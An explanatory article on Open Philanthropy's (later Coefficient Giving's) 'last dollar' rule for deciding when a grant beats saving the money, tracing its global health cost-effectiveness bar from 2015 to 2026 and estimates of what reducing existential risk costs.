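# Open Philanthropy's "last dollar" problem: how good must a grant be to beat saving the money?

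## What is the "last dollar", and why would knowing its value settle when to give?

The "last dollar" is the least valuable dollar that a funder expects to give away from the money it has. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that began as a project inside GiveWell and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. GiveWell searches for the charities that do the most good per dollar, mainly in global health. Open Philanthropy took on a wider range of causes, including scientific research, farm animal welfare and the risk of human extinction.

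Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures' *Giving Now vs. Later*, from 2015, records the couple's goal of giving away the vast majority of their wealth in their lifetimes and leaving no endowment. A few years later, the philosopher William MacAskill, in *When should an effective altruist donate?*, put the foundation's potential assets at $11 billion and its grants at over $200 million a year, about 2% of those assets. The other 98% remained unspent, so Open Philanthropy had to compare every possible grant with what the same money might achieve over the next half-century.

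### The rule

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, set out the rule in a podcast interview of January 2021, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. It starts from diminishing returns. A sensible funder takes the best opportunities first, so each further dollar in a field does less good than the one before. Because the pot is finite, a funder who gives a dollar today has to drop another from the plan, and will drop the least valuable one, the "last dollar". By making the grant, the funder gives up the good that the last dollar would have done.

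A funder who makes a grant worse than the last dollar would have done more good by saving the money. If the funder instead turns down a grant better than the last dollar, it could do more good by making that grant and giving up whatever the last dollar would have paid for. The only plan that can't be improved by moving money between grants and savings is to fund everything that beats the last dollar each year and save the rest. A funder who knew the last dollar's value would therefore know when to give, without needing a separate theory of how patient to be.

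("Last" is a matter of rank here. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, pictured the last dollar as money that goes out much later, when the capital is running down, but the least valuable dollar in a good plan can fall in any year, including this one.)

Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, described the same idea as a list of every grant that Open Philanthropy could make this year and in each of the next 50 years, ranked by expected good per dollar. Open Philanthropy would set money aside for these grants from the top down until the money ran out. The last grant funded would be the bar for all the others.

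### Two years instead of fifty

In an invented example, every grant costs $100 million and savings earn nothing. This year's four grants do 20, 12, 8 and 5 units of good per dollar, and next year's do 15, 9, 6 and 4.

| Rank | Good per dollar | Available | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | this year | $100m |
| 2 | 15 | next year | $200m |
| 3 | 12 | this year | $300m |
| 4 | 9 | next year | $400m |
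| 5 | 8 | this year | $500m |
| 6 | 6 | next year | $600m |
| 7 | 5 | this year | $700m |
| 8 | 4 | next year | $800m |

A foundation with $500 million can afford the top five grants. Its last dollar is worth 8, and it gives $300 million this year and $200 million next year. It turns down this year's grant worth 5 even though it has the cash, because next year the same money will pay for a grant worth 9.

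If another donor with the same aims arrives next year with $200 million, the two can together fund the first seven rows. The value of the last dollar falls to 5, and the foundation should give $400 million this year, since the new donor will cover most of what it was saving for. MacAskill makes the general point that if money from like-minded donors is going to grow, diminishing returns are a reason to give more now.

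The date of the other donor's spending matters as much as the amount. Suppose the newcomer arrives this year and insists on spending all $200 million at once. The two still get seven rows down and the last dollar is still worth 5, but the foundation should now give only $200 million this year and keep $300 million. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, found an extreme version of this among funders who differ in patience. In the simplest settings, the patient funders spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later.

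The bar also depends on the foundation's own wealth. If the $500 million fell by 40%, the money would run out at row three, so the last dollar would be worth 12 and this year's giving would drop to $200 million. The 40% is based on a real fall of about that size, which Berger and Favaloro reported in Open Philanthropy's available assets during the first half of 2022, when stock markets dropped. They also concluded that fewer resources mean a higher bar.

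The illustration leaves out the return that savings earn. A dollar that the foundation keeps for a year at a return of r becomes 1 + r dollars, so a grant now has to do more than (1 + r) times as much good per dollar as the grant it displaces next year. At 5% this hardly matters in the two-year case. The $200 million held back grows to $210 million, and the extra $10 million pays for part of the grant worth 6, but today's grant worth 8 is still well above 1.05 × 6 = 6.3. The return matters a lot over longer gaps. After six years at 5%, one dollar becomes $1.34, and spending that on a grant worth 6 does slightly more good (1.34 × 6 = 8.04) than spending the original dollar on a grant worth 8 today.

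### Spending over decades

Nobody has the fifty-year list, but a funder can use a few growth rates instead. Cotra described such a model, which a colleague she named only as Peter was building for Open Philanthropy's work in global health. It was a more complex variant of one by the economist Philip Trammell, whose paper *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) deals with how much a philanthropist should spend on present projects and how much to invest for future ones. The two main forces are that capital grows in the market and that opportunities to do good decline, because other funders take them up and some problems shrink without help.

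The simplest version has three quantities:

- r, the yearly return on capital;
- d, the yearly rate at which the good done by a given amount of spending declines;
- n, the speed at which returns diminish within a year. Raise a year's spending by 1% and the marginal dollar does about n% less good. At n = 0.5, doubling a year's budget yields only 41% more good.

The last-dollar rule then requires the marginal dollar to do equally well in every year, after allowing for investment growth. If it didn't, the funder could gain by moving money from one year to another. Waiting a year adds r to what a dollar can do and takes away d. For diminishing returns to cancel the difference, spending has to grow by (r − d)/n a year. With no deadline, only one starting level lets spending grow at that pace and use the whole fortune without overrunning it, and that level works out as a constant share of whatever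 capital remains:

share given each year = r − (r − d)/n = (d − r(1 − n))/n

*Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* writes the same formula in different notation, as (rη − r + δ)/η, where δ is a discount rate on future good in general. It credits the original result to Frank Ramsey (1928) and this formulation to Trammell. A funder who also worries about losing the money, or about a catastrophe that makes it worthless, can add the yearly probabilities of those events to d.

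With r at 5% and n at 0.5, the three values of d produce very different foundations. The final column adds a 50-year deadline to the same model.

| Opportunities decline by | Share given each year, no deadline | Capital | First-year share, 50-year deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | −1%, so give nothing | grows 5% a year | 1.5% |
| 4% a year | 3% | grows 2% a year | 3.9% |
| 10% a year | 15% | shrinks 10% a year | 15% |

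The funder gives nothing when d is below 2.5%, gives only out of the return when d is between 2.5% and 5%, and draws down capital when d is above 5%. The 5% threshold doesn't depend on n, because capital shrinks whenever opportunities decline faster than money grows.

Saving everything for ever would be a mistake, because the money would never do anybody any good, but the argument for waiting still has force. Trammell made it in an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...*. At the 7% a year that US stocks have averaged over the past century, money doubles about once a decade and grows roughly a thousandfold in a hundred years. Any reason for spending now instead of in a century has to outweigh that factor of a thousand.

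Tuna and Moskovitz's goal of giving within their lifetimes rules out waiting a century. Cotra said that the team usually worked with a span of several decades, trying deadlines such as 50 or 100 years, and that Peter's model could include a deadline while Trammell's could not. The table's last column shows that a deadline most affects a funder who would otherwise save. At d = 2%, it raises first-year giving from nothing to 1.5%, and the share reaches about 9.5% of the remaining money with ten years to go. A deadline barely changes the spending of a funder who was already giving away 15% a year.

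In July 2022 Berger and Favaloro reported a result from Open Philanthropy's own simulation, which was much more complex than the formula. The best bar in the simulation was one at which Open Philanthropy would spend roughly 8–10% a year of the remaining assets meant for work like that of GiveWell's charities. With r and n as above, the formula gives the same result if opportunities decline by 6.5–7.5% a year. Berger and Favaloro called the exercise very rough and its finding stylized, but the spending rate is well within the range at which a foundation draws down its capital.

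Yearly limits on how much grantees can absorb are a reason to spread giving over time. Cotra pointed out that an organisation that could use $10 million in each of ten years can't necessarily use $100 million in one. In the formula, such limits mean a higher n. If n rises from 0.5 to 1, the funder facing a 2% decline gives 2% a year instead of nothing, while the funder facing a 10% decline gives 10% instead of 15%. The tighter the limits, the closer both come to spending only the return on their capital.

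Learning can favour either giving now or waiting. Donors have a reason to wait if they will learn from other people's trials and research anyway, and MacAskill thinks that for almost every donor, most progress in knowledge comes this way. A very large funder is a partial exception because it learns about a field by making grants in it. Karnofsky considered substantial early giving the fastest practical way for Open Philanthropy to become better informed, which is why Good Ventures was prepared in 2015 to hold early grants in an unfamiliar cause to a looser standard.

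Assuming a steady rate of decline also leaves out the value of having money available when an unexpectedly good opportunity appears. MacAskill illustrates this with a simple model he calls "watch then pounce". The best grant today does 1 unit of good per dollar. Each year there is a 10% chance that a new opportunity appears that does 2 units per dollar, and if it doesn't, the best grant gets 20% worse. After seven years the chance that the opportunity has appeared is 52%, so waiting for it is worth at least 0.52 × 2 = 1.04, slightly more than giving at once, even though each year of waiting has a 90% chance of making the best grant worse. But if the new opportunity can absorb only a fraction of a funder's billions, it hardly changes what the last dollar will buy.

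Cotra did not expect a constant share to be right for work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential), because spending on that work should rise and fall with the risk.

### What the rule leaves open

Everything above assumes that the future is known. In the table, a difference of two percentage points in d separates giving nothing from giving 3% of a fortune every year, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the decline of opportunities over half a century that precisely. If recipients' incomes grow at 2.25% a year, MacAskill's figure for world economic growth, and the value of a dollar to them is inversely proportional to their income, then d is at least 2.25%. That is just below the point at which giving starts, so the answer depends on guesses about everything else.

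In 2016, Karnofsky's "very tentative, unstable guess" was that the last dollar would do more good than a gift that day to GiveWell's top charities. His rough argument supposed four separate developments, each with a 10% chance of opening up billions of dollars' worth of grants five times as good as those charities: a new view of the far future's moral importance, a new view of animals, a large funding need in a cause such as AI risk or pandemic preparedness, and something nobody has thought of. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Even if the saved money did no good in the other 66% of cases, it would average 1.7 times as much good as the top charities. If each chance were only 5%, which no evidence he had could rule out, that minimum would fall to 0.93 times, which is worse than giving now. Karnofsky thought the exercise was of very limited use for deciding on particular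 grants.

Ranking grants also requires a common unit. Open Philanthropy has one for helping people alive today. *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* measures good in dollars to an average American and assumes that doubling anyone's income does the same amount of good, so a dollar does 100 times as much for someone 100 times poorer. That is why the first benchmark for the last dollar, direct cash transfers to very poor people, was valued at "100x". There is no agreed exchange rate between that unit and a better life for a caged hen or a slightly smaller chance of extinction. By the time that paper was published, Open Philanthropy had given up applying the benchmark to every grant, because some grants aim to help animals or future generations. By 2021 Cotra and her colleagues were estimating more than one last dollar. They measured the one for global health against GiveWell's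 charities and the one for existential risk in dollars per world saved, with a first estimate of about $200 trillion. Ranking both kinds of grant on one list would require deciding how many doubled incomes a saved world is worth.

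## How did Open Philanthropy set the bar for global health, and how has it moved?

In November 2015 Good Ventures asked GiveWell how much to give to GiveWell's top charities, which could have used $100 million or more. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, explained in GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) that Good Ventures would have a yearly budget, and that a grant within it would have to look significantly better than a fixed benchmark.

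The budget was 5% of available capital, the least that US law lets a private foundation pay out in a year. Tuna and Moskovitz could also expect to earn about that much on their money after inflation, so the fortune would stay roughly the same size while the staff learned the job. In the first two years the budget never limited grants, so the choice of grants depended on the benchmark. On MacAskill's later figure of $11 billion, 5% is $550 million, and in 2016 Karnofsky expected the year's completed investigations to yield somewhat more than $100 million of grants.

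The benchmark was direct cash transfers to very poor people. Karnofsky chose it because he believed that programmes like GiveDirectly's could absorb very large sums at any time in the next couple of decades. The last dollar could always go to such a programme, so it would do at least as much good as a cash transfer. Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger later gave the incomes behind the 100x figure, which were about $290 a year for GiveDirectly's recipients and $34,000 for the average American. After 10% in overheads, $34,000 could double the incomes of about 106 recipients for a year. To match cash, a grant to raise American incomes had to raise them by about $100 per dollar spent.

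Karnofsky knew the floor might be too low. But he couldn't yet see where several billion dollars' worth of much better grants would come from, and he preferred to err on the side of giving.

By this standard, most of the top charities deserved all the money they could use. Karnofsky still recommended only $44.4 million, to leave room for other donors. If Good Ventures filled every funding gap, GiveWell would have nothing left to recommend to the public, whose gifts to these charities it projected at tens of millions of dollars that year. If Good Ventures waited and filled whatever gaps the public left, each public gift would only save Good Ventures money. If it matched the public dollar for dollar, small donors' choices would determine how much it gave. Karnofsky settled on a fixed share, which was either all of the $24.9 million in "must-fund" gaps or half of a wider set of gaps that beat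 cash transfers and suited individual donors, whichever was more. Half of the wider set turned out to be the larger amount.

### The reversal of 2016

A year later, Karnofsky guessed that the last dollar would do more good than the top charities after all. GiveWell rated those charities, except GiveDirectly, as 3 to 7 times as cost-effective as giving cash, so he had raised his estimate of the last dollar a lot. He attributed most of the change to further thought and discussion. Open Philanthropy had also made many more grants, which made it easier to imagine billions of dollars' worth of outstanding ones.

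His supporting calculation reached a 34% chance of a fivefold improvement by treating four 10% chances as independent, and a lot depends on that. The arithmetic that follows is not Karnofsky's. Suppose the four possibilities come true together or not at all. The chance of a fivefold improvement is then 10%, and everything depends on what the money does the other 90% of the time:

- If the fallback is as good as the top charities, the last dollar averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 times their value, and saving wins.
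- If the fallback is a fifth as good, it averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68 times, and giving now wins.

Waiting breaks even if the fallback is 0.56 times as good as the top charities. GiveWell estimated in 2016 that cash transfers were between a seventh and a third as good, so a foundation that ended up falling back on cash would have lost by waiting. The possibilities are probably partly independent. A funder who came to care more about the far future would probably also see a larger need for money in AI safety, while a new view of farm animals has little to do with either. The more the possibilities overlap, the more the case for saving depends on the top charities, or something nearly as good, still being able to use the money decades later.

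Taken alone, the new guess implied giving the top charities as little as possible. Karnofsky recommended $50 million, about the same as the year before, and Berger and GiveWell's Elie Hassenfeld arrived at the same figure for similar reasons. Karnofsky thought the usual arguments for spreading money across worldviews justified only the first $10–20 million, and he based the rest on what he called conservatism. The difference between minimising and maximising these gifts could exceed $100 million a year, and a funder that swung between the two whenever its opinion changed would make it very hard for charities and other donors to plan. He was also unsure enough of his opinion that he expected it to change.

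Karnofsky was also uneasy about putting everything into unconventional causes. When speculative work looked far more valuable to him than bed nets, he worried that he had made some basic mistake, and he didn't think guessing the probability of a mistake was a good way to handle that worry. He wasn't sure this intuition was reasonable. The gifts did not shrink. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that Open Philanthropy recommended about $90 million for the top charities and related work the following year.

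### All or nothing?

Ben Hoffman, who had worked with both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, objected to Good Ventures funding only part of the top charities' needs in *GiveWell*, a series of blog posts begun in 2016. He argued that if saved money would do less good than the top charities, Good Ventures should fund them fully and let other donors move on to their next-best cause, and that if it would do more good, Good Ventures should give them nothing. Karnofsky had said in 2015 that his best guess, held very loosely, was that current opportunities were better than future ones. Hoffman concluded that GiveWell was advising a foundation to leave children unprotected from malaria so that members of the public could go on saving a life for about $3,500.

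The dilemma is less stark than it sounds, because a charity's first million dollars does more good than its tenth. Under the last-dollar rule, a funder gives to a charity until the next dollar there would do no more good than the last dollar in the funder's plan. Hoffman allowed for this, and Good Ventures had completely filled the most valuable funding gaps. The disagreement was over gaps where money would do only somewhat more good than the last dollar.

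Karnofsky replied to Hoffman that the behaviour of other donors was the deciding factor for the top charities. In 2015 he had thought the last dollar only a little worse than the top charities, while the public's money would do much less good if Good Ventures drove it elsewhere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dollar to a top charity does 1 unit of good, the last dollar does 0.9, and a public donor's next-best gift does 0.2. An extra dollar from Good Ventures to a top charity gains 0.1 units if nobody reacts, but each public dollar it drives away loses 0.8. The extra dollar therefore does net harm if it drives away more than 12.5 cents.

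Hoffman answered that somebody who picks the same charity as you probably has a decent second choice. If the public's next-best gift is worth 0.8 in the example, Good Ventures can drive away 50 cents before it does harm. He also relayed the researcher Carl Shulman's point that a fixed share only delays the problem, because public donations this year shrink the gap that GiveWell uses to calculate next year's share.

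Michael Dickens, commenting on the 2015 post, suggested testing how donors respond by experiment, for instance by filling all the gaps one year and matching donations the next. Karnofsky declined because his concern was how donors would behave over the long run, and one or two years of data wouldn't have changed his mind. His objection to the experiment is fair, but it left the size of the effect, on which the whole argument depends, to judgement.

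### From 100x to 1,000x

After 2016, Open Philanthropy's view about its last dollar was of little use in choosing grants. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) moved towards first dividing the capital among worldviews, taking account of how plausible each was and how much was at stake if it was right. Open Philanthropy expected about 10% to go to "straightforward charity", modelled on GiveWell's top charities. It could then set a separate bar for global health without first deciding how much animals or the far future mattered.

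Cash transfers were no longer the right benchmark for the bar. In 2015, GiveWell had three top charities that it rated 5–10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. They had room for about $145 million, and Good Ventures could plausibly have filled it all. By the end of 2018, there were seven top charities, rated at roughly 5–15 times cash, with room for $290 million. The best remaining funding gaps were about 8 times as cost-effective as cash. Berger therefore proposed in July 2019 that the bar for helping people alive today was closer to 1,000x than 100x.

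Many of Open Philanthropy's own grants did not appear to meet the new bar. Berger looked at 33 of its larger grants in US policy and scientific research, worth $73 million in all, for which staff had made rough estimates in advance. All 33 were estimated at 100x or better, but only eight reached 1,000x, and one grant, to the mosquito-control project Target Malaria, made up more than half of the money in those eight. The estimates were probably generous, since the staff who made them already wanted to fund the grants. However, a portfolio of risky grants can pay off through one or two big successes, and the average of the 33, weighted by size, was slightly above 1,000x.

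The next revision, *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework* (Favaloro and Berger, 2021), kept the bar at about 1,000x, but this was now a lower standard because Open Philanthropy had raised the value it placed on health. It had valued a year of healthy life at $50,000, equal to raising 100 people's incomes by 1%. It doubled this to $100,000, partly because families in Kenya and Ghana, in a survey that GiveWell had commissioned, valued an extra year of life at 2.1 to 3.8 years of income. With the new valuation, the old bar was equivalent to roughly 1,300x.

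Meanwhile, the total funding that Open Philanthropy expected GiveWell's charities to receive, including its own, had about doubled since 2019. Open Philanthropy set n, the rate at which returns diminish, at 0.375 for these charities, so doubling the funding makes the marginal dollar 23% less effective (1 − 2^−0.375), which reduces 1,300x to 1,000x. Some other changes raised the headline figure and others lowered it, but these two explain most of why it stayed the same.

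Open Philanthropy gave a rough reason to doubt that research or advocacy could have kept the bar higher. If charities could save lives at any scale for the cost it then expected from GiveWell's marginal grants, $20–35 billion a year would prevent all of the world's five million yearly deaths of children under five. To do ten times as much good per dollar, $3 billion a year of other grants would have to achieve as much as ending child mortality. Much better grants may well exist on a smaller scale, but they don't determine the value of the last dollar if a large funder can fund them all and have money left over.

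Because the units changed, the cost of a healthy year of life is a better guide to the bar's history than the multiple. The last column below shows this cost, which is the value of a healthy year divided by the bar.

| Date | Bar | Value of a healthy year | Most a funder would pay for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100x | $50,000 | $500 |
| 2019 | about 1,000x | $50,000 | $50 |
| 2021 | about 1,000x | $100,000 | $100 |
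| 2023 | about 2,100x | $100,000 | $48 |
| December 2025 | about 2,000x | $100,000 | $50 |
| July 2026 | about 1,000x | $100,000 | $100 |

In 2021 Open Philanthropy also began to count fewer years of healthy life gained for each child saved, so the bar for programmes that prevent children's deaths fell by a third rather than a half. Open Philanthropy wasn't confident that either the bar or the estimates it compared with the bar were right to within a factor of two.

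### Up to 2,000x and back

The 2021 modelling implied that the bar should fall by about 4% a year, but it doubled within two years. It rose because Good Ventures' assets fell, Open Philanthropy shifted money between its portfolios, and its staff found better grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025). The higher bar sharply reduced Open Philanthropy's funding for GiveWell's recommendations. Open Philanthropy had committed $300 million in 2021 and $350 million in 2022, but in 2023 Berger and Oehlsen announced $300 million to cover three years.

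Good Ventures' assets then recovered by about 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025. With n at 0.375 and nothing else changed, that increase would have cut the bar by 14%. The bar fell by only 5%, to 2,000x, because new programmes on lead poisoning, economic growth and other causes had added grants good enough to absorb much of the extra money. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* explains that new opportunities raise the bar by displacing the grants just above it.

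At the same time, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $175 million for 2026 alone, mainly because it had changed how it converted GiveWell's estimates into its own. Researchers from the two organisations had assessed samples of each other's grants. On GiveWell's grants, their estimates differed by 11% on average. On Coefficient Giving's grants, its own estimates were roughly three times as high as GiveWell's, compared with 1.27 times in a similar exercise in 2022. Coefficient Giving gave the two teams' views equal weight and, after also correcting the share of GiveWell's benefits that come through health, marked up GiveWell's figures by 44%. This markup raised the value Coefficient Giving assigned to a programme that GiveWell rated at 9 times its benchmark from about 1,400x, well short of the bar, to about 2,000x, just above it.

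### The surge of 2026

Seven months later, in July 2026, Coefficient Giving halved the bar, announcing that it would now pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life. It also raised that year's commitment from $175 million to $1 billion. The main reason, according to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), was that it expected much more money for global health in the coming years, both from Good Ventures and from other donors.

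As in the two-year example, the prospect of new donors was a reason to give more now. Coefficient Giving wanted to save lives while doing so was still cheap, before the new donors funded the best opportunities. It also wanted charities to start hiring and expanding immediately so they could use the larger sums when they came. A secondary reason was that advanced AI, if it goes well, might make the world so much richer that global health needs less charity later, which would also lower the value of the last dollar.

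GiveWell's charities gained most because their returns diminish slowly. If the bar halves, the amount worth spending on them rises more than sixfold, given an n of 0.375 (2^(1/0.375) = 6.3), where n measures how quickly returns diminish. For research and advocacy, where Open Philanthropy had guessed that n was nearer 1, the amount only about doubles.

GiveWell was lowering its own threshold for the same reason, from 8 to 6 times its benchmark (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). By Coefficient Giving's conversion, its own new bar of 1,000x was only about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale. The weakest grant GiveWell would make was therefore about a third better than Coefficient Giving's weakest, which was a reason to move money to GiveWell until the two thresholds were equal. The lower threshold explains only part of GiveWell's growth. GiveWell attributed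 about $90 million of its 2026 grants to the change, in a year when its total grants looked likely to rise from $418 million to around $1 billion. It had also doubled its research team in two years and sought larger grants.

Coefficient Giving called the $1 billion a one-off surge. On 30 November 2026 it committed $3.5 billion more, bringing the total to $4.5 billion over three years: $1.5 billion of the new money is for GiveWell's main grantmaking in 2027, and $2 billion is for malaria across 2027 and 2028. Spending it all will be hard. By that date Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommended grants in 2026, worth $373 million, or a little over a third of the year's $1 billion.

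The order of the official reasons had also changed. In July, Good Ventures' long-standing wish to spend faster came third, after the expected money and AI. In November, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, named Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend faster as the main driver and gave the expected money and the need to build capacity as reasons why doing so made sense. The effects of the donors' wish and the expected money are hard to separate from outside. Donors who want to finish sooner have in effect chosen an earlier deadline, which lowers the bar even if no new money appears.

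The expected money is itself uncertain, since much of it depends on the price of what Coefficient Giving called "extremely volatile assets". If those assets lose value, as they did in 2022, the foundation will have paid $100 each for healthy years of life that it could later have bought for less.

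## What would the last dollar buy if it went to reducing existential risk?

Longtermist giving aims mainly to improve the long-run future, which in practice mostly means reducing existential risk. Open Philanthropy had no benchmark for this giving comparable to cash transfers, which could absorb its whole fortune. The fields devoted to existential risk were tiny compared with that fortune, and Open Philanthropy already couldn't find as many grants in them as it wanted to make. It was therefore unclear whether billions of dollars more would achieve anything.

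In 2018 and early 2019, Open Philanthropy hoped to expand to its peak level of giving, and the answer affected which worldviews should get most of the increase. Staff were fairly confident that global health could spend all the money well. If longtermist giving would run out of good uses for the money partway, there was much less reason to give it a larger share, even for somebody who cared most about the far future. In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra described her search for a "GiveDirectly of longtermism", one big programme that could absorb a very large sum at roughly constant returns. The programme only had to be a reasonable use of the money, and she expected Open Philanthropy to find better ones.

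### Buying a year of better defences

Cotra turned to biosecurity largely because it could absorb a lot of money. Biotechnology is expensive, and the field already employs many scientists whom a funder could pay to work on the worst pandemics. Work on AI risk consisted mostly of people thinking, which is cheap, and so few people did it that a funder might not find anyone to give the money to. Open Philanthropy had also looked at climate change, though not in great depth, and concluded that working on it was a much less promising way to protect the long-run future than working on AI or biosecurity.

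The programme would speed up the response to new pathogens. At the time, developing and distributing a vaccine or antiviral took several months to a year from the discovery of a new virus. Cotra thought heavy spending in many areas might cut the wait for a first rollout to a month or a few weeks. Some of the money would go to vaccines that target a mechanism shared by a family of viruses and so might also work against an engineered strain. Some would pay for manufacturing and stockpiles. The rest would pay for tools to sequence a virus where the first case appears, work out the structure of its proteins and predict which molecules will bind to them, so that drug developers need less trial and error.

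Cotra expected the world to develop such defences eventually without Open Philanthropy's help, so she counted only the time gained, which she put at several months to a year. If rapid defences would have arrived in 2041 and the programme brings them forward to 2040, it removes some share of one year's existential risk from pathogens. Written as a formula:

cost per world saved = C / (t × b × s)

C is the cost of the programme, t the number of years gained, b the yearly existential risk from pathogens, and s the share of that risk the defences would remove.

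The result was about $200 trillion per world saved. The programme itself would cost billions, and the larger figure comes from dividing that cost by the small fraction of a world it would save in expectation. Cotra didn't give her inputs in the interview, but hypothetical ones can reproduce the result. Suppose the programme costs $10 billion and gains one year, the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the defences remove half of it. The programme then lowers existential risk by 0.005 percentage points, and $10 billion divided by 0.00005 is $200 trillion.

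The estimate also depends heavily on the invented inputs. If the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000, a world would cost $20 trillion, and if it were 1 in 100,000, a world would cost $2,000 trillion. No one can measure the chance that a pandemic ends civilisation in 2040, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The assumption of constant returns matters too. The $200 trillion figure is an average over the whole programme, so if the first billion dollars gains more time than the last, the last dollar does less good than the average.

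Still, Cotra meant the figure to be conservative. In practice Open Philanthropy would spread its money across several fields, and she thought AI work was more cost-effective at the time. She expected that advantage to shrink as more money went into AI, until the last dollar spent there did less good than a dollar spent on biosecurity, which is why Open Philanthropy funded both. The calculation she described also leaves out the people faster vaccines would save in ordinary pandemics.

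### Is $200 trillion a good price?

Cotra called the price of $200 trillion "quite good in the scheme of things" because it was less than two years of world output, or about 18 months of everyone in the world working on the problem. The comparison depends on how you measure world output. In 2020 it was roughly $85 trillion at market exchange rates, which makes $200 trillion about 2.4 years' worth. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, output was a little over $130 trillion, which gives Cotra's 18 months. In a review of such estimates, *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) uses a round figure of $100 trillion a year, which gives exactly two years. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about the risk itself.

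A grantmaker choosing between causes needs the price in smaller units. At $200 trillion per world saved, reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points costs $20 billion. If losing the world means the death of all 8 billion people now alive, the price is $25,000 per life saved.

By government standards, $25,000 is a very low price for saving a life. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that rate, cutting everyone's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points is worth $1,000 per American, or about $330 billion in total. The programme would cost $20 billion, so the United States could justify it by the benefit to its current residents alone.

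NunoSempere estimates that the best global health charities can save a life for about $5,000, a fifth of the cost per life of Cotra's programme. Whether the programme beats global health therefore depends on how much one values people who don't exist yet.

Open Philanthropy's 2021 bar for global health was $100 per year of healthy life. To meet that bar, a programme that saves the world for $200 trillion has to yield roughly 2 trillion healthy years, which is 250 years of humanity at its present size. Few people alive today have more than 80 years left, so the programme falls short unless future people count too. It clears the bar easily for someone who counts them equally and expects humanity to survive for thousands of years.

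But counting future people equally isn't quite enough, because they also have to survive the other dangers. If the yearly risk of extinction from all causes stayed at 0.4%, humanity could expect about 250 more years and the programme would only just match global health. At 1% it would fall well short. Cotra said in the interview that a long human future on Earth might not be enough to make existential risk the top priority. The strongest case for longtermist giving depends on humanity eventually reaching a much safer state, perhaps by spreading into space. If it does, the future may be at least ten orders of magnitude larger than the present, and the difference between $25,000 and $5,000 per life stops mattering.

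### A floor or a bar?

In November 2021, Linch Zhang asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how much a funder like Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. His own answer, which NunoSempere describes as a gut feeling about the grants on offer, was between $100 million and $1 billion. Cotra's $20 billion was 20 to 200 times as much.

Zhang found the gap very confusing. If Open Philanthropy's last dollar bought risk reduction at $20 billion per 0.01 points, then by its own rule it should have been funding almost anything with a plausible claim to reduce existential risk. Zhang had the impression that projects far better than that rate were going unfunded. He wondered whether grantmakers were perhaps a hundred times less optimistic than he was about work on risks other than AI.

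The simpler explanation, which other people in the discussion gave and Cotra's own account supports, is that $20 billion was the cost of one deliberately unambitious programme. That made it a floor under the value of the last dollar, not the bar a grant had to clear. Zhang then asked what use a floor was. A funder can safely refuse any grant that does worse than the floor, but hardly any serious proposal does. If a grant costs $1 billion per 0.01 points, the funder still can't tell whether to make it, because the last dollar might be better or worse than that. To be sure that a grant is worth making, a funder needs a ceiling on the last dollar's value, and Cotra hadn't estimated one.

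The reply was that the floor was meant for a different question, which is whether longtermist giving could use the money at all. Anyone who already thinks the long-run future matters a great deal can conclude from it that at least $10 billion would have a worthwhile use. This seems right, and it is the purpose Cotra gave for the project. But Zhang's objection is also right, since a funder can't use a number this low to choose between two biosecurity grants.

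NunoSempere compares the confusion to shopping for headphones. He once estimated that a good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him, but he would be foolish to pay that much when excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, a donor who would rather spend $20 billion on reducing existential risk by 0.01 points than on global health should still look for the cheapest way to get that reduction. The most a donor would pay and the lowest price available are easy to mix up. A table in *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge’s Climate Change Fund*, drawn from answers to Zhang's question and private messages, lists Cotra's figure as Open Philanthropy's bar, next to an anonymous respondent's bar that is 20 times as demanding.

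NunoSempere also tried to set limits on what a donor should pay. For the lower limit, he supposed that the people trying to reduce existential risk spent all their money and eliminated the risk completely, which would cost about $5.4 million per 0.01 percentage points. For the upper limit, he imagined a project that employed 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduced the risk from 100% to zero. That would cost about $3 billion per 0.01 points (with a range of $400 million to $23 billion), and he considered anything more expensive a warning sign of gross inefficiency.

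| Basis of the estimate | Price of 0.01 percentage points | Price per person now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Spending all the field's money to end all the risk (NunoSempere) | $5.4 million | $7 |
| Gut feeling about grants on offer in 2021 (Zhang) | $100 million to $1 billion | $125 to $1,250 |
| A vast international project (NunoSempere) | about $3 billion | about $3,750 |
| Matching global health at $5,000 per life, with no value on future people | $4 billion | $5,000 |
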